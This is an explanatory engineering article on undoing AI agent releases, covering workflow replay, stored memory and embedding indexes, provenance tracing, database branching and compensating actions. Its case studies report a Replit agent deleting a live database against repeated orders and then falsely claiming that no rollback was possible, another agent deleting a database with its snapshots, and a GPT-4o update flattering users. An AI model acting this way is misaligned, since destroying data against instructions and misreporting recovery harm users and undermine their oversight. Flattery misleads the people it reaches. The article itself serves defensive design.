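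Longer tasks often run in a workflow system, which records each step so that the work can resume after a crash. One such system is Temporal, whose *TypeScript SDK developer guide* lists integrations with agent toolkits from OpenAI and Google. To resume a task, the system runs the code again from the top and compares each call with the recorded history. Diagrid explains that if the call matches, the system returns the recorded result and moves on. If it doesn't, the workflow fails.

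| Step | History recorded under Version 2 | Version 1's code | Result on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the request | Read the request | Match |
| 2 | Check the warranty | Order a plumber | Mismatch, so the workflow fails |

Small changes can cause this. In the Temporal forum thread *Trouble with non-determinism*, a user reported adding a two-second pause, after which workflows that were in the middle of retrying a step began to fail. The user then put the pause behind a version check, but the check still let those workflows run it, so they kept failing.

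Patching, Temporal's usual protection, can block a rollback. A patch lets new code follow the old path for workflows that began before the change, and adds a marker to the history of workflows that take the new path. According to Temporal's *Versioning*, a workflow task fails on replay if the history contains a marker that the code doesn't produce. Version 1 predates the patch, so it fails on every unfinished workflow that has the marker. Temporal can instead keep each workflow on the code that started it, which avoids the mismatch but keeps the faulty Version 2 in service until its workflows finish.

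A replay can also succeed and still carry over Version 2's mistakes. Temporal requires workflow code to behave the same way each time, so calls to outside services, such as a language model, go into separate "activities" whose results it records. During a replay, Temporal reuses the recorded result instead of calling the model again. If the two versions differ only in their model, Version 1 resumes without an error and acts on the output of Version 2's model.

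### Embeddings from another model

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. To search its notes, an agent calculates an embedding of the request and looks for the closest ones in the index. A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of two lists *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

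The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. But each embedding model has its own code. Here is a simplified case with only two numbers per text:

| Text | Version 1's model | Version 2's model |
|---|---|---|
| "Leaking tap" | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| "Broken window" | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1) |

Each model works well by itself. After the rollback, Version 1 codes a search for "leaking tap" as (0.9, 0.1), but the index still holds Version 2's codes. The search has a similarity of 1 with the window note and 0.22 with the tap note, so the agent gets the wrong note.

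Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a mismatch between the two models usually gives scores that look random. Two random lists of 1,024 numbers typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero. Many searches return the best few matches however low they score, so the agent still gets notes that have little to do with the request. If the two models produce lists of different lengths, the database normally rejects the search, so the problem is easier to notice. The notes are intact either way, and the company can recalculate the index from them.

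### Notes that always parse

Comparing the two versions can reveal format failures, but a note in plain language has no format to break. Suppose Flat 12's landlord approved a single £480 repair by email, and Version 2 wrongly recorded this as "Flat 12's landlord approves repairs up to £500". Three weeks after the rollback, Version 1 finds the note and orders a £450 repair without asking. No program reports an error, and the order looks like any other. Version 1 still meets the condition for a safe rollback, because it interprets the note as written.

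Other notes may suit only the version that wrote them. Version 1 can't follow "Use the bulk-order tool for more than three repairs" if it doesn't have that tool. "Don't check invoice totals twice" may be good advice for a model that rarely makes arithmetic mistakes, but not for an older model that makes more of them.

LangChain distinguishes technical compatibility (new code can load and run on saved state) from business compatibility (existing runs keep following the old business rules). It describes business compatibility problems as less common. That may be true of a conversation that ends within an hour, but a note in an agent's long-term memory can affect decisions for months.

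A faulty release can also leave wrong values in an ordinary database, such as double bookings at a clinic, but a developer can search the code for everything that reads the bookings table. The effects of the agent's note about Flat 12 are harder to trace, because it might affect a repair order, a letter to the landlord or a reply to the tenant, depending on which notes the agent retrieves.

### Experiments on stored records

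Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how an agent's stored records affect its later work. They tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024:

- EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records (2,392 tasks).
- AgentDriver predicts the path a car should take (2,000 tasks).
- CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks from network traffic (1,200 tasks).

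Each record contained a task and what the agent had done. Before each new task, the agent retrieved the one to four most similar records and used them as examples. Every run of an agent started with the same 100 or 180 records, but the rule for adding new ones varied. Under the strictest rule, the researchers compared each result with the known answer and stored the record only if the result was right or, in the driving tasks, close enough.

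| Records added | EHRAgent, tasks solved | AgentDriver, tasks solved | CIC-IoT Agent, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that passed the strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding every record gave worse results than adding none, though the difference for the network agent is too small to be meaningful. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to what they call experience-following. The more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output, even when that output was wrong. They found the same pattern in the driving agent with two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

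A memory with many errors can still be useful. The health-records agent's "judge" was just the agent's own signal that it had finished. This let in about 1,780 new records, but the agent solved only about 750 tasks, so at least 58% of the new records were wrong. The agent still solved nearly twice as many tasks as it did with no new records. But a similar filter lowered the driving agent's success rate. An operator therefore can't assume that deleting everything a withdrawn version wrote will improve the older version.

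Deleting selected records is also risky without a reliable way to judge them. In another experiment, the researchers removed records that had led to poor results after repeated use. The network agent's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when they judged the results against known answers, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model did the judging.

One test roughly resembles rolling back an agent while leaving its damaged notes in place. The researchers added random errors to the stored paths in the driving agent's starting records and prevented it from storing anything new. Its success rate dropped rapidly within 500 tasks, so the errors already in memory were enough to harm its performance.

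The results from Xiong and colleagues are good evidence that agents copy their stored examples, including the errors. But the researchers didn't replace an agent's model partway through a run. Their network agent started with records that GPT-4o had written and GPT-4o-mini read, but the paper doesn't compare these with records GPT-4o-mini had written itself. The results don't show how strongly an older model follows a newer one's notes, or whether the models of 2026 are better at ignoring bad examples. The records were also worked examples, and a short note about a landlord may influence an agent differently.

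### Why the damage can grow after the rollback

If an agent copies an error from a stored record and saves the result, its next search may find two wrong records instead of one. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. Because of it, the older version can keep adding wrong records after a rollback restores it.

A simple model gives an idea of the scale. Suppose the store holds *N*₀ records at the rollback, *W*₀ of them wrong. The older version makes no new mistakes of its own, but each time it retrieves a wrong record, there is a chance *c* that it copies the error and stores it. If it retrieves one record at random per task and the store grows to *N* records, the expected number of wrong ones is about

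*W* = *W*₀ (*N* / *N*₀)^*c*

Say the rollback leaves 1,000 records, 20 of them wrong, and Version 1 adds 100 a day. After 30 days, there are 4,000:

| Chance of copying and storing an error | Wrong records after 30 days | Of these, written by Version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 60 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 |
| 10% | 23 | 3 |

If the company then deletes everything Version 2 wrote, it removes only the original 20 wrong records. In the worst case, 60 remain, all attributed to Version 1. Checking results before storing them reduces *c*, which is probably one reason the strict rule did so well in the experiments. Real agents retrieve similar records rather than random ones, so the errors would build up in one kind of task, such as repairs at Flat 12, and the overall error rate might hardly change.

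### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, late on Sunday. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

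An automatic rollback would probably not have helped, because an alarm based on error rates or user ratings can't detect a fault that users enjoy. OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve the release measured sycophancy.

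ChatGPT can save facts about a user and bring them into later conversations. OpenAI wrote that this memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. Suppose a user described a plan to put his savings into a friend's restaurant, and the model praised it and saved "has a sound plan to invest in a restaurant". The previous model could still have read that judgement after the rollback. OpenAI's account doesn't discuss the memories saved while the update was in service, so outsiders can't tell from it whether this happened, or how often. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so even a rare effect could have reached many people.

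### The Replit database, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything, including eleven times in capital letters. The app used the same database for development and live data, so changes the agent made during development could affect real records.

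The agent then falsely wrote that no rollback was possible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and on 18 July he posted that "the rollback did work" (reproduced by LatestLY). Fortune (2025) reported that he had recovered the data "manually", but his own posts are better evidence. According to Replit's documentation at the time, which The Stack quotes, a rollback included database changes. SaaStr explains that the agent had no access to this documentation.

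In this case, what Replit calls a rollback restored an earlier copy of the data. Switching the agent to an earlier model would not have recovered any records. SaaStr doesn't say how old the restored copy was or whether any later work was lost. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", which many news reports repeated. The same model made the false claim about recovery, so its message is poor evidence of why the deletion happened.

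Replit afterwards separated development databases from live ones, which makes another deletion like this less likely but also changes how a user recovers from one. Replit says a rollback now returns the app's files, its development database and the agent's memory to an earlier checkpoint, and never touches the live database. However, *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, part of Replit's documentation, describes restoring the development database as an option the user has to select. Restoring the agent's memory is a useful precaution against wrong notes, though it also discards correct ones.

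A user now restores a live database separately, by default to any second in the previous seven days. After a restore, the user can go back further but can't move forward again, so it makes sense to try the latest moment that seems safe first. To return the code and the live data to the same moment, the user restores the database, rolls back to the matching checkpoint and then publishes the app again.

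Recovery also depends on whether the agent could reach the backups. Prisma, which makes database tools, links to a report of a coding agent that deleted a cloud database and its snapshots. In that case, a true statement that rollback was impossible would look the same as the false one Lemkin received, so the operator has to check the backups independently.

### What rewind features cover

Coding agents often have a "rewind" or "checkpoint" feature that undoes their recent work. Most of these cover files, and some cover only part of them. Anthropic documents the limits for its coding agent, Claude Code, which makes a checkpoint at every user prompt:

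| Change made during a session | Does rewinding undo it? |
|---|---|
| A file edited with the agent's own editing tools | Yes |
| A file changed, moved or deleted by a shell command | No |
| A file edited by a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts | Usually not |
| A file reached through a symbolic or hard link | No, but a warning gives the number of files skipped |
| A file edited by the user or in another session | Normally not, unless this session also edited it |
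| A database row or a sent email | No |

Rewinding doesn't undo file changes made by shell commands. This is probably the most important gap, because agents use shell commands constantly. An agent might edit one file with its editing tool and then run a command that renames a function in 40 others. Rewinding restores the first file but leaves the other 40 changed, so the program may no longer run. Claude Code also keeps the saved files for only the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them after about 30 days.

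Coding agents differ in what their checkpoints cover. Cline saves the state of the project's files after every tool use, including shell commands. Tabnine doesn't make checkpoints for shell commands. It also makes none in the mode where the agent acts without asking for approval, which is when a user is most likely to need one. Kiro's checkpoints last only until the session ends and don't include files outside the working directory.

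Restoring files and conversation separately can leave them inconsistent. Claude Code lets the user restore the code and keep the conversation, which is useful for trying a different approach. But the conversation then describes edits that are no longer in the files, and the agent may build on them unless the user mentions the change. It may be more dangerous for the conversation to lose actions whose effects remain, because the agent can repeat them. In an August 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, a user of that coding agent complained that a chat had returned to an old snapshot and "would replay already-executed actions". This is one unconfirmed report, but if the lost actions included an order or a payment, the customer might pay twice.

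At the property company, a rewind feature like these would undo little of what Version 2 wrote. It might restore working files and edited instructions from a recent session, but it wouldn't change the repair orders, the scheduled tasks or any notes stored in a database.

### How far the comparison with other software holds

Much of the earlier advice on rollbacks applies unchanged to agents, including the warnings about renamed fields and about canary releases that share data with the old version.

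Data that outlives a rollback is harder to inventory when an AI agent wrote it. In most software, developers can search the code for the places where it saves data. An agent chooses what to write while it is working, and if it can run shell commands, it may create a file anywhere it has permission. The operator has to build the inventory from the agent's permissions and logs of what it did.

Rollback tests are also less conclusive for agents than for databases. A database usually gives the same result each time it tries to open a file, but an agent may follow a bad note in one run and ignore it in another, so the test has to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes. Suppose Version 1 normally makes mistakes in 2% of tasks, and notes left by Version 2 raise this to 4%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 1,140 tasks with the notes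 and as many without them.

The claim that a newer version's notes will mislead an older one still rests mostly on argument rather than measurement. The notes might even help. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, good records more than doubled the health-records agent's success rate, so an older model might do better with a stronger model's notes than with its own. The property company could test this by giving Version 1 the same repair requests with three memories: the notes as they stood on Monday morning, the notes as Version 2 left them, and the notes Version 1 would have written itself during those five days.

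## Making an agent's stored state reversible

An operator can undo most of what an agent writes to the operator's own systems, but only if the operator prepares before the agent starts writing. This procedure applies when an operator deploys a new agent version or gives an existing version wider permissions, because the wider permissions let that version write to stores that nobody has reviewed.

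1. List every store the agent has permission to write to.
2. Stamp every write with the agent version, the run and the records the agent had read.
3. Keep the earlier value whenever the agent changes or deletes something.
4. Give the trial version a small share of the tasks, and let it write only to a separate branch or a holding area.
5. Run the old version on a copy of the memory that includes the new notes.
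6. Merge the new notes after a bake period, in batches that can be withdrawn.

A branch is a copy of the data that changes independently of the original. A holding area is simpler. It keeps new notes in a separate table until someone approves them.

The operator should enforce step 4 with access rights, because instructions aren't enough. Replit's agent deleted a live database after repeated orders to change nothing. The trial version needs read-only access to the main memory and no access to the history or the backups. Some products already support part of this. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a store shared across an organisation might be read-only while each user's own store accepts both reads and writes.

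### What to record with each write

Suppose the trial version writes the mistaken note about Flat 12, whose landlord had approved only a single £480 repair. A useful stamp would look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Note | "Flat 12's landlord approves repairs up to £500" |
| Agent version | 2 |
| Run | 1183 |
| Records read | Email 7741, note 2210 |
| Earlier value | "Ask Flat 12's landlord before ordering repairs" |

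Anyone who doubts the note can open email 7741, see what the landlord approved and restore the earlier value. The agent's software should fill in the stamp, because a language model may leave out a source or invent one.

Existing formats record only part of what is needed to reverse an agent's stored state. *MemShift* (2026) compares three formats for moving an agent's memory between systems. All three record where an item came from. Only one, MIF, can record which version of a source document the agent used, and that field is optional.

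An agent's orders and emails need links to the notes they were based on, so that if a note is wrong, operators can find the actions that relied on it and correct them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends this, but only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back.

### Three ways to remove 9,000 notes

Suppose a large property company's agents handle 40,000 requests a day. A trial version handles 5% of them for three days, or 6,000 requests, and writes 1.5 notes per request, or 9,000 notes. The company has skipped step 4, so all the agents share one memory. Agents on the old version read 180 of the new notes and then write 400 notes of their own. The company then finds that the trial version treats one-off approvals as permanent, and withdraws it.

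To compare the remedies, we assume that 5% of the 9,000 notes are wrong (450) and that 5% of the 400 repeat an error (20). The old version writes one note per task, which comes to 114,000 over the three days. That total includes the 400, and the other 113,600 are sound.

| Method | Wrong notes removed | Wrong notes missed | Sound notes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything the trial version wrote | 450 | 20 | 8,550 |
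| Follow the recorded sources | 470 | 0 | 8,930 |
| Restore a snapshot from before the trial | 470 | 0 | 122,530 |

Deleting notes by author is the easiest method, but it misses all 400 further notes because they are stamped with the old version. Restoring the snapshot removes them but discards three days of everyone's work, including corrections by staff. It also brings back notes that tenants had asked the company to delete during those three days.

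Following the sources takes one query, if a table called `note_sources` links each note to the records its author had read:

```sql
WITH RECURSIVE affected AS (
  SELECT id FROM notes WHERE agent_version = '2'
  UNION
  SELECT s.note_id
  FROM note_sources s JOIN affected a ON s.source_id = a.id
)
SELECT id FROM affected;
```

The query starts with the 9,000 notes, adds every note whose author had read one of them, and repeats until it finds no more. Here it returns 9,400.

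Most of those notes are sound, so the company should hide all 9,400 from searches at once and put the good ones back after checking them. It also has to test that hidden notes stay hidden. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) cites a study of five memory systems in which none enforced every withdrawal. Two could return a withdrawn record ranked above its replacement, although one did so only after the testers overrode its default filter.

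With a separate branch, the old version's agents could not have read the 180 notes, so the 400 would not exist. The company would have only the 9,000 to sort through and could take its time.

### How well source tracing works

Tracing depends heavily on complete records. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that withdraws everything derived from a bad item, rebuilds what it can from sound sources and returns only items that pass a check. The tests used recorded agent tasks in which someone deletes or corrects a source, or a tool changes. Six existing memory systems left between 70% and 94% of the affected items in use. The new method left none, but this follows from its design as long as every link is on record. Removing 1% of the links left 17.7% of the affected items in use, and removing 5% left 61.8%.

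The loss is so large because one missing link hides everything further along the chain. If an item depends on a chain of *k* links and each is missing with probability *p*, tracing fails to reach it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *k* = 19, the formula gives 17% and 62%, close to the measured figures. The property company's 400 notes are only one step away from the trial version's, so losing 1% of the links would hide about four notes. The chains get longer as the company waits.

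*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that traces what depended on faulty memories, keeps anything with other support, and reruns only the steps that the answer needs. The researchers compared it with simpler remedies on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support. Each method started with a failed task and a list of the faulty memories.

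| Method | Answers corrected | Corrected answers that failed again later | Sound memories kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source tracing | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% |
| A language model decides what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% |
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% |
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% |

More than a quarter of the repairs made by tracing didn't last. Rerunning nearly every step reduced that share to 7.1%, but took 24 model calls per case instead of about six. The results also provide little evidence about notes like the 400. Of the 143 derived memories that might have needed removal, 141 passed the method's check for other support. That check is lenient, since one sound source is enough to keep an item, even if the source supports only part of it. The researchers ran each configuration once.

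*MemShift* found that even a complete list of what an agent read only approximates what a note depends on. An agent may retrieve four notes and use only one, so tracing can mark sound work as suspect. Tracing can also miss work that the trial version influenced, and this error is harder to find. Suppose the trial version tells a tenant that repairs up to £500 need no approval, and she repeats this in an email a week later. The old version saves it as a fact, with her email as the source, and the records contain no link to the trial version.

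Tracking influence through summaries and paraphrases is still an open problem, according to the 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*. The company can catch some of these cases by searching for distinctive details, such as "£500" near "approve", in notes that tracing didn't reach.

### Testing the old version, then merging

In the example, the old version's agents read only 2% of the new notes in three days. A test on randomly chosen requests would also involve few new notes, because few of the requests would bring one up. The company should choose requests whose searches return at least one new note, and give the agent simulated tools so that the test doesn't order any plumbers. Detecting a rise in the mistake rate from 2% to 4% takes about 2,280 test tasks, which use around 6% of the company's normal daily computing.

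People should also read a random sample of the notes before the merge. If they check 300 and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. Up to 90 of the 9,000 could still be wrong, so the company needs to be able to withdraw a batch later.

The main objection to a separate branch is that it hides what happens when versions share a memory. Old agents may misread new notes and copy the mistakes into their own notes, and these mistakes can build up over weeks. Testing on a copy covers only the first step, so the merge needs its own gradual release. The company might first show 500 of the notes to a few old-version agents for a week, keep those agents' writes in a branch too, and then compare their mistakes with those of the other agents.

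A branch can also cause trouble during the trial. If the trial version promises a tenant a visit on Thursday and the old version answers her next message, the old version won't have a record of the promise. Each tenant should stay with one version throughout the trial, and promises and orders should go into the shared business records immediately. General lessons, such as which landlords approve what, can stay in the branch until the trial ends.

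### When people edit the same records

Staff will keep correcting records in the main memory while the trial version works in its branch. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a database layer that compares the main copy and the branch with their common starting point. If both have changed the same row, the operator can stop the merge, keep the main version or accept the branch's version.

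The layer treats two edits to one row as a conflict even if they change different columns. For example, a staff member might correct a tenant's phone number while the trial version changes the tenant's preferred visiting time. Accepting the branch's row brings back the wrong number, and keeping the main row loses the new time. It's safest to stop and let a person combine the two rows, or to keep the main row if there are too many conflicts to review.

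Some conflicts involve no shared row. If a landlord has set a limit of £1,000 a month, each side might add one £600 order and stay within it. The merge would accept both orders, and their total would exceed the limit. Gou and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem, so the company has to repeat its checks on the merged data before anyone uses it.

A script that undoes edits should likewise restore an earlier value only if the current value is still the one the trial version wrote. Otherwise, it may erase a later correction.

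### Changing the memory format or the embedding index

Two-phase deployment works for an agent's memory format, but the first release has to add both code and instructions for the new fields. Suppose approvals change from plain sentences to records with an amount, a repair and an expiry date. An old agent can read such a record without error and still ignore the date, because nothing in its instructions explains it. The tests therefore have to check what the agent does with an expired approval. The second release starts writing the new records. Any change of model should be a separate release, so that the company can return to the old model and still read both formats.

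An index of embeddings needs the expand-and-contract sequence, because one model's embeddings are useless to another:

| Step | Indexes updated | Index searched | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Create the new index and write new notes to both | Both | Old | Delete the new index |
| 2. Add the existing notes to the new index | Both | Old | Delete the new index |
| 3. Switch searches | Both | New | Switch searches back |
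| 4. Stop updating the old index | New | New | Add the missing notes to the old index, then switch back |
| 5. Delete the old index | New | New | Rebuild the old index |

Deletions have to reach both indexes as well, or a note that a tenant asked to remove will reappear after the switch back.

For 20 million notes, each represented by 1,024 four-byte numbers, a second index takes about 82 GB. Filling it at 500 notes a second takes about 11 hours. Keeping both indexes up to date takes only two extra minutes of computing a day for 60,000 new notes. If a trial version uses a new embedding model, it needs the complete second index even when it handles only 5% of the traffic, because it has to search all the old notes too.

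Step 4 is reasonable once a rollback is unlikely. After 30 days without updates, the old index would lack 1.8 million notes, and adding them would take an hour. Adding them requires the old embedding model, so a company that rents the model should check when the supplier plans to retire it.

### What memory products and databases provide

Several products now keep a history of an agent's memory. Anthropic logs which agent and session each memory came from, and lets developers return to an earlier version. Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, saves every edit as a commit in Git, the system programmers use to track changes to code. Its background agents edit separate working copies, and Letta's *Context Repositories* explains that these may diverge for a time so that several agents can work at once. A trial version could also edit its own copy. These are only descriptions of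 features, so operators should still practise restoring last week's memory with their own agents.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested returning an agent's memory to an earlier state, using a system that takes a snapshot of the whole memory at every write. The agent took in a long conversation, went back to an earlier point and answered questions as if the rest had never happened. With one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the agent scored 36.1% on one set of conversations. It scored 28.9% when it searched the unrestored memory instead, and 2.3% when it was told to ignore later events. This supports restoring the data itself, although 36.1% is a low score.

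ChronoMem also accepts requests such as "go back to before the Paris trip", but it chose exactly the right version only 20.5% of the time on those conversations, so an operator should give the version number instead. A rollback also deletes all later versions, so anyone who wants to study the trial version's notes has to export them first. The system updates its search index only after restoring the memory, on a best-effort basis, so the index may not match the restored memory.

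Su and colleagues point out that other tools cover less. Google's Vertex AI keeps separate revisions of each memory, so restoring one doesn't return the others to the same moment. The rewind function in Google's agent toolkit covers only one session.

For business records, several databases offer branches. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested Neon, Dolt, Tiger Data and Xata on five kinds of agent work, and none finished all five within two hours each. Neon's hosted service stopped at 20 live branches. Dolt created branches quickly, but its reads became up to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that many systems took seconds or minutes to create a branch.

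The benchmark imitates agents that try out hundreds of possible states, so these results matter less for a three-day trial, which needs only one branch. Waiting a minute to create that branch does no harm. The ability to compare and merge branches is more important. Neon lacks this ability, which Dolt has, so a company using Neon would have to write its own merge.

Gou and colleagues report much better speeds for Git4Data. It branched a 100 GB table in 0.2 seconds using about 300 KB, while a full copy took nearly two minutes and 34 GB. Merging a million changed rows took 16 seconds. Most of the authors work for the company that makes the underlying database, so an independent test would be useful. Merging requires both sides to have compatible schemas, so it's best to avoid schema migrations during a trial. Because each named snapshot prevents the database from deleting old data, storage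 grows until someone deletes the snapshots.

### Undoing what the agent did with its tools

Restoring an agent's memory doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as placing a repair order. Research on this problem mostly adapts the saga, a 1987 idea that divides a long piece of work into steps and gives each one a compensating action. *SagaLLM* (2025) saves the inputs, outputs and context of each step and records which steps depend on which, so that it can run the compensations in order. STRATUS, as *POLAR* (2026) describes it, keeps a stack of the actions its agents have taken, and an "undo agent" reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes holding back a task's effects until the result passes a check.

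A saga is only as good as its compensating actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) looks for one to match each tool, and notes that an agent told simply to recover has to infer the details from its context and the tools' descriptions. It seems safer for the operator to write them beforehand. For the property company, they might be:

| Action | Compensation | Works until |
|---|---|---|
| Order a plumber | Cancel the order | The plumber sets out |
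| Change a visiting time | Restore the old time and tell the tenant | The visit |
| Pay an invoice | Ask for a refund | The supplier refuses |
| Email a promise to a tenant | Send a correction | She has acted on it |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that an email can't be unsent, and that compensation gets harder when several agents' actions overlap. If one agent cancels an order that another has since added work to, the cancellation removes both agents' work.

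If a trial version has wider permissions, the company can avoid much of this by delaying its actions. A version newly allowed to pay invoices, for example, should at first queue payments for staff to release. Once staff have approved a few hundred without a correction, the company could release small payments automatically and keep queuing larger ones.

### Personal data in the history

A history that makes writes reversible also keeps personal data after someone asks for it to be deleted. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a test in which a memory system generated 967 notes from 2,795 conversation turns, so deleting a message left any notes based on it in place. Version 2.2.1 of the popular memory tool mem0 copied the text of deleted memories into its history table.

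*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers planted invented facts in 50 conversation histories, then deleted only the original records. Some of the facts survived in summaries, with a leakage score of about 0.2 in the worst-affected part of the memory. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) likewise found that deleting only the messages that match a request isn't enough. Her system records how messages depend on one another and uses these dependencies to determine what else to delete.

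The source records used to undo a bad release can therefore also help honour a deletion request. The operator follows the links from the tenant's messages, deletes or rewrites the notes that depend on them, and removes the same text from the history. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* interface has a command for redacting an old version, so that returning to an earlier version won't bring back the removed text.

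Backups are harder, because few systems can delete one person's data from an old copy. The company can keep a list of deleted record numbers and apply it after every restore, before any agent reads the data. It can also encrypt each tenant's notes with a separate key and destroy the key on request, although this misses details that an agent has copied into a note about someone else. The company can limit the problem by keeping the history only as long as a rollback is realistic, perhaps 30 or 90 days.

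### When to repair the notes instead

Removing the trial version's notes makes sense if there are few of them, if nobody can tell which are wrong, or if the original sources are gone. In the 9,000-note case, removing them all would discard 19 sound notes for every wrong one. A roll-forward repair, which corrects the wrong notes and keeps the rest, is better when the error follows a pattern and the company can still check the sources.

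The trial version's error follows a pattern. If 600 of the 9,400 notes mention a landlord's approval, staff can compare those 600 with the original emails. At two minutes per note, this takes 20 hours, compared with more than 300 for all 9,400. Each corrected note should carry a new stamp and a link to its email, so that a later search for the trial version's work doesn't include it.

A language model could do the comparison faster, but people should check a sample of its decisions. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, one agent's accuracy fell when a language model chose which records to delete. Automatic repair may also save fewer items than the operator hopes. Zhao and colleagues' method returned between 5% and 45% of the items it tried to repair, depending on the data and the kind of change.

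Whichever remedy the company chooses, it should hide the suspect notes first. When Zhao and colleagues left affected items in use during the repair, it took about half as long, but agents could still access every one of those items. If the property company hides 600 notes about approvals for a few days, its agents will ask landlords more often than necessary, but if it leaves the notes in place, agents could order repairs that nobody has agreed to pay for.
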